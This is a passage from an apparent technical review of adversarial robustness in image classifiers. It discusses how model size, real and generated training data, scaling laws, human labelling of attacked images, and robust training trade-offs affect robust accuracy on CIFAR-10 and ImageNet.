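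Some scaling studies use attacks that do not search for the worst perturbation. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the success rate of attacks falls by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a workshop paper that uses the same kinds of attack, finds a similar logarithmic trend with the amount of data across 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks include random perturbations, masks over parts of the image, and ordinary corruptions such as blur. They succeed against a 50-layer ResNet about half the time, whereas an ordinarily trained network of this type has a robust accuracy of zero under AutoAttack. These trends therefore provide little evidence about stability in the sense of the theorems.

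### Extra images, real and generated

Carmon and colleagues applied self-training to CIFAR-10 using 500,000 unlabelled images from a large web collection. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) instead added 50 million images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used 300 million generated images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024).

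The table shows results for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The robust accuracies are for AutoAttack, except in the first row, where Schmidt and colleagues used projected gradient descent. This attack repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the loss. The first number in a WideResNet's name is its depth, and the second is its width multiplier.

| Year | Added images | Network | Parameters | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
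|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | None | Wide residual network | Not stated | 87% | 47% |
| 2019 | 500,000 real | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | None | WideResNet-34-20 | 185 million | 85.3% | 53.4% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated | WideResNet-94-16 | 365 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The last figure is the highest that Croce and colleagues list for CIFAR-10. From 2019 to 2024, the networks grew tenfold while the data also grew, so the two effects cannot be separated from the table alone, but they can be with other entries on the leaderboard. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16 with and without extra real images, and its robust accuracy was 65.9% with them and 57.1% without. In 2021, they trained three networks of different sizes with 100 million generated images.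 Robust accuracy rose with size, from 58.5% at 11 million parameters to 63.4% at 36 million and 66.1% at 267 million.

More data and larger networks thus each helped when the other factor was held fixed. The smallest network with generated images did slightly better than a WideResNet-70-16 with 24 times as many parameters but no extra data. A shortage of parameters therefore cannot have been the main reason for robust accuracies below 58% on CIFAR-10.

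Attacks could, in principle, fail more often on networks trained with more data because they miss input changes that would fool those networks. Carmon and colleagues also reported gains of more than five points in certified accuracy, which cannot come from weak attacks because certified accuracy is measured without them.

### What generated images add

Using generated images to make up for a shortage of data is odd when the generator was trained on the same data. If a generator is trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, its output depends on those images, random noise and the assumptions built into the generator. The generator and classifier together therefore amount to one learner trained on 50,000 examples.

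Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network entirely on generated images, and it reached 71.7% robust accuracy. If their generators used no data beyond the original training set, that set contained enough information for this result. In that case, the 47% robust accuracy reached in 2018 was not a statistical limit like the lower bound in the Gaussian model, which holds for every possible learner. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. This may still be true of training directly on the 50,000 images, but the limit would then come from the training method.

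Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, offer a less favourable explanation. They found that large generated data sets contain images much more similar to the test images than the original training images are. The test images with the closest matches gained most, and training on only the most similar 1% of the generated images could give about the same robustness as training on all of them. They conclude that leaderboards may overestimate how well robustness generalises.

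But a learner cannot pick out that 1% without access to the test images. If the generator was not trained on them, it should produce close matches to other new images of the same kind as often. The gain would then hold for images that resemble CIFAR-10, though it might not extend to photographs from another source. The result still suggests that most of the 300 million images contribute little to robust accuracy on any particular test set.

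### Scaling laws for CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness depends on size, data and data quality together. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. Each training step included a ten-step attack, which made it about nine times as expensive as an ordinary step. The researchers then fitted the loss on attacked test images with the formula

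$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The other quantities are fitted constants, and $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the generated images. More parameters shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither reduces $E$.

Training compute is proportional to $ND$, so the formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. With good generated images, the number of parameters $N$ should grow as the 0.48 power of compute and the number of images $D$ as the 0.52 power. Given a hundred times the compute, the best model has about nine times the parameters and trains on about eleven times as many images.

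By this rule, the 267-million-parameter network of 2023 was too large for the compute used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a WideResNet-82-8, which has 79 million parameters, on about 3.4 times as many images. The smaller network's robust accuracy was 71.6%, almost one percentage point higher than the larger network's.

The law of robustness applies only to networks that fit label noise, and a network trained on most of its images only once or twice has little opportunity to memorise that noise. The result therefore does not contradict the law, though it is the opposite of what someone would expect if they read the law as a rule about robust accuracy. It does show that the law is a poor guide to choosing a network's size in this kind of training.

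The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with perfect generated images and unlimited compute. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Training their best network took slightly over $10^{21}$ operations. A billionfold increase in compute would therefore raise robust accuracy by about 16 percentage points, or less than two points for each tenfold increase.

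This prediction extends far beyond the range of the experiments and assumes WideResNets, one version of adversarial training and a power law that continues unchanged. The constant $E$ is the loss not explained by model size or data in the formula, so a different architecture or training method could have a different limit. The fit supports the narrower conclusion that further progress from scaling up this particular method would take a very large amount of compute.

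### Images that people also misjudge

Part of the remaining error may be impossible to remove. AutoAttack succeeded against Bartoldson and colleagues' best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled about 64% of these attacked images correctly on average. If people labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.5%, close to the fitted limit.

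The researchers used the answers of the three people and the language model GPT-4 to classify 727 attacked images as invalid, meaning that the images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. The network and most of the people made the same mistake on 39% of these images. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5% instead of 73.7%.

The distances between sampled images can be misleading. CIFAR-10 images with different labels are at least 0.21 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, yet changes of at most 0.031 led people to assign some images to another class. If those judgements are right, no classifier that agrees with people can be stable on those images.

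Several features of the human test make the agreement between 90% and 90.5% less meaningful. All three viewers belonged to the research team, and they also mislabelled some of the unaltered images. The images were altered to fool the network, so the 90.5% does not measure how well people would label images altered to fool people. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that attacks on more robust networks are more likely to fool people, so the human figure could change if the attack targeted a more robust network.

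Even if people and networks were equally accurate, they might not draw the same boundaries between categories. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with four robust ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two of the classifiers confidently choose different labels, and asked 60 people which of the two labels fitted better. Each classifier predicted individual answers about half the time on images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority view of the other participants predicted them about 86% of the time.

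The first of these figures is partly a product of the design. The two classifiers always disagree, so exactly one matches any given answer and their average has to be 50%. A more informative test used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training at a small radius evidently leaves the boundary far from where people would put it in some regions, although these artificial images may be unlike those a network normally classifies.

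### Separating size from data on ImageNet

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together. To save compute, they trained mostly on small versions of the images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-size images with stronger attacks. The table gives their ImageNet results under a 20-step projected gradient attack with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are models of increasing size. "Images seen" counts an image each time it is used in training.

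| Network | Distinct training images | Images seen | Compute ($10^{19}$ operations) | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 1.3 million | 0.29 billion | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | 1.3 million | 0.29 billion | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | 1.3 million | 0.29 billion | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | 13 million | 0.29 billion | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | 13 million | 0.83 billion | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
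| ViT-H | 13 million | 0.83 billion | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | 400 million | 2.6 billion | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | 1.3 billion | 5.2 billion | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Some pairs of rows nearly isolate the effect of one factor. With compute and the total number of images seen held fixed, training ViT-L on 13 million distinct images instead of 1.3 million raised its robust accuracy by 1.4 points. Training almost three times as long on the larger set added another 2.2 points. Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H helped much more on the larger set, where it added 2.2 points, than on the smaller one, where it added 0.2.

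The largest gains, in the last two rows, are also the hardest to interpret. Data and training time increased together, and model size also increased in the last row. The added images came from the web with captions instead of class labels, so the researchers changed the loss to match each image to its caption using a separate text network. That network may have contributed useful information about the classes.

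The paper's largest network, with about a billion parameters, had a robust accuracy of 71.0% under AutoAttack and a standard accuracy of 83.9%. The best earlier robust accuracy listed in the paper was 59.6%, from a network with 197 million parameters and about a twelfth of the compute. The billion-parameter network was also more stable in norms it had not trained on, with a robust accuracy of 70.4% at an ℓ2 radius of 2. Robust accuracy had not levelled off at the largest scale tested. However, ViT-H, trained on the same images, was only 1.2 points behind the largest network under AutoAttack, so most of the improvement over earlier work did not require the final increase in size.

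In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (October 2025), Wu, Huang and colleagues reported 71.5% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack using generated images. They credit both the generated data and larger networks. They also had to counter a form of overfitting that appeared when the loss began to oscillate. The tables of Croce and colleagues, where the highest ImageNet figure is 59.7%, include neither this result nor that of Wang and colleagues. As Bunzel notes, the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the top entries are not a reliable guide to the best results in 2026.

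The percentages for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are similar but not comparable, because the radius for ImageNet is half as large, and ImageNet has far more pixels per image and a hundred times as many classes.

These trends alone do not show which theorem explains them. Robust accuracy may rise slowly with data because a stable boundary takes many examples to locate. But the extra examples could also help by ruling out fragile features that gradient descent would otherwise learn, even though a better algorithm could have succeeded with the original data. Larger networks may do better because smaller ones cannot represent a stable boundary, or because larger ones are easier to train. Telling these explanations apart would require a theorem that predicts how fast robust accuracy improves on images, but the known bounds have constants that are far too loose or assumptions that images do not meet.

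### The standard accuracy that robust networks give up

Papers on robust training usually report the standard accuracy of the robust network but not that of an ordinary network for comparison. Bunzel added this comparison for 186 robust networks from the leaderboard. The table shows the average loss of standard accuracy in percentage points. The third column compares each robust network with an ordinary one of exactly the same architecture, where a published figure exists. The last column compares the ten most robust networks with the best ordinary network of any kind that used no extra data.

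| Data set, norm and radius | Robust networks | Loss, same architecture | Loss of the ten most robust, against the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of ten, and the loss is much larger. Neither the third column nor the last perfectly isolates the loss due to stability. The third includes many older networks, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 only 41 of the 98 have an exact match. The last mixes the effect of robust training with that of a better architecture.

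An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has a standard accuracy of 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of zero, according to Croce and colleagues. In 2019, a robust version trained with the 500,000 extra images of Carmon and colleagues was 5.1 points less accurate on unaltered images. In 2023, training the same architecture with generated images reduced this gap to 2.3 points and raised robust accuracy from 59.5% to 67.3%. Standard and robust accuracy improved together, so the 2019 network had not reached a limit where one could improve only if the other fell. The true gap in 2023 was probably larger than 2.3 points, because the ordinary network was trained only on the original images.

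Some of the loss in standard accuracy also comes from using a single network for both accuracy and stability. MixedNUTS combines the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one. On CIFAR-100 it has a standard accuracy of 83.1% and a robust accuracy of 41.8%, compared with 75.2% and 42.7% for the most robust single network on the leaderboard. The robust figures are only upper limits, and a combination of networks may be harder to attack than a single one, but these results suggest that most single robust networks lose more standard accuracy than stability requires.
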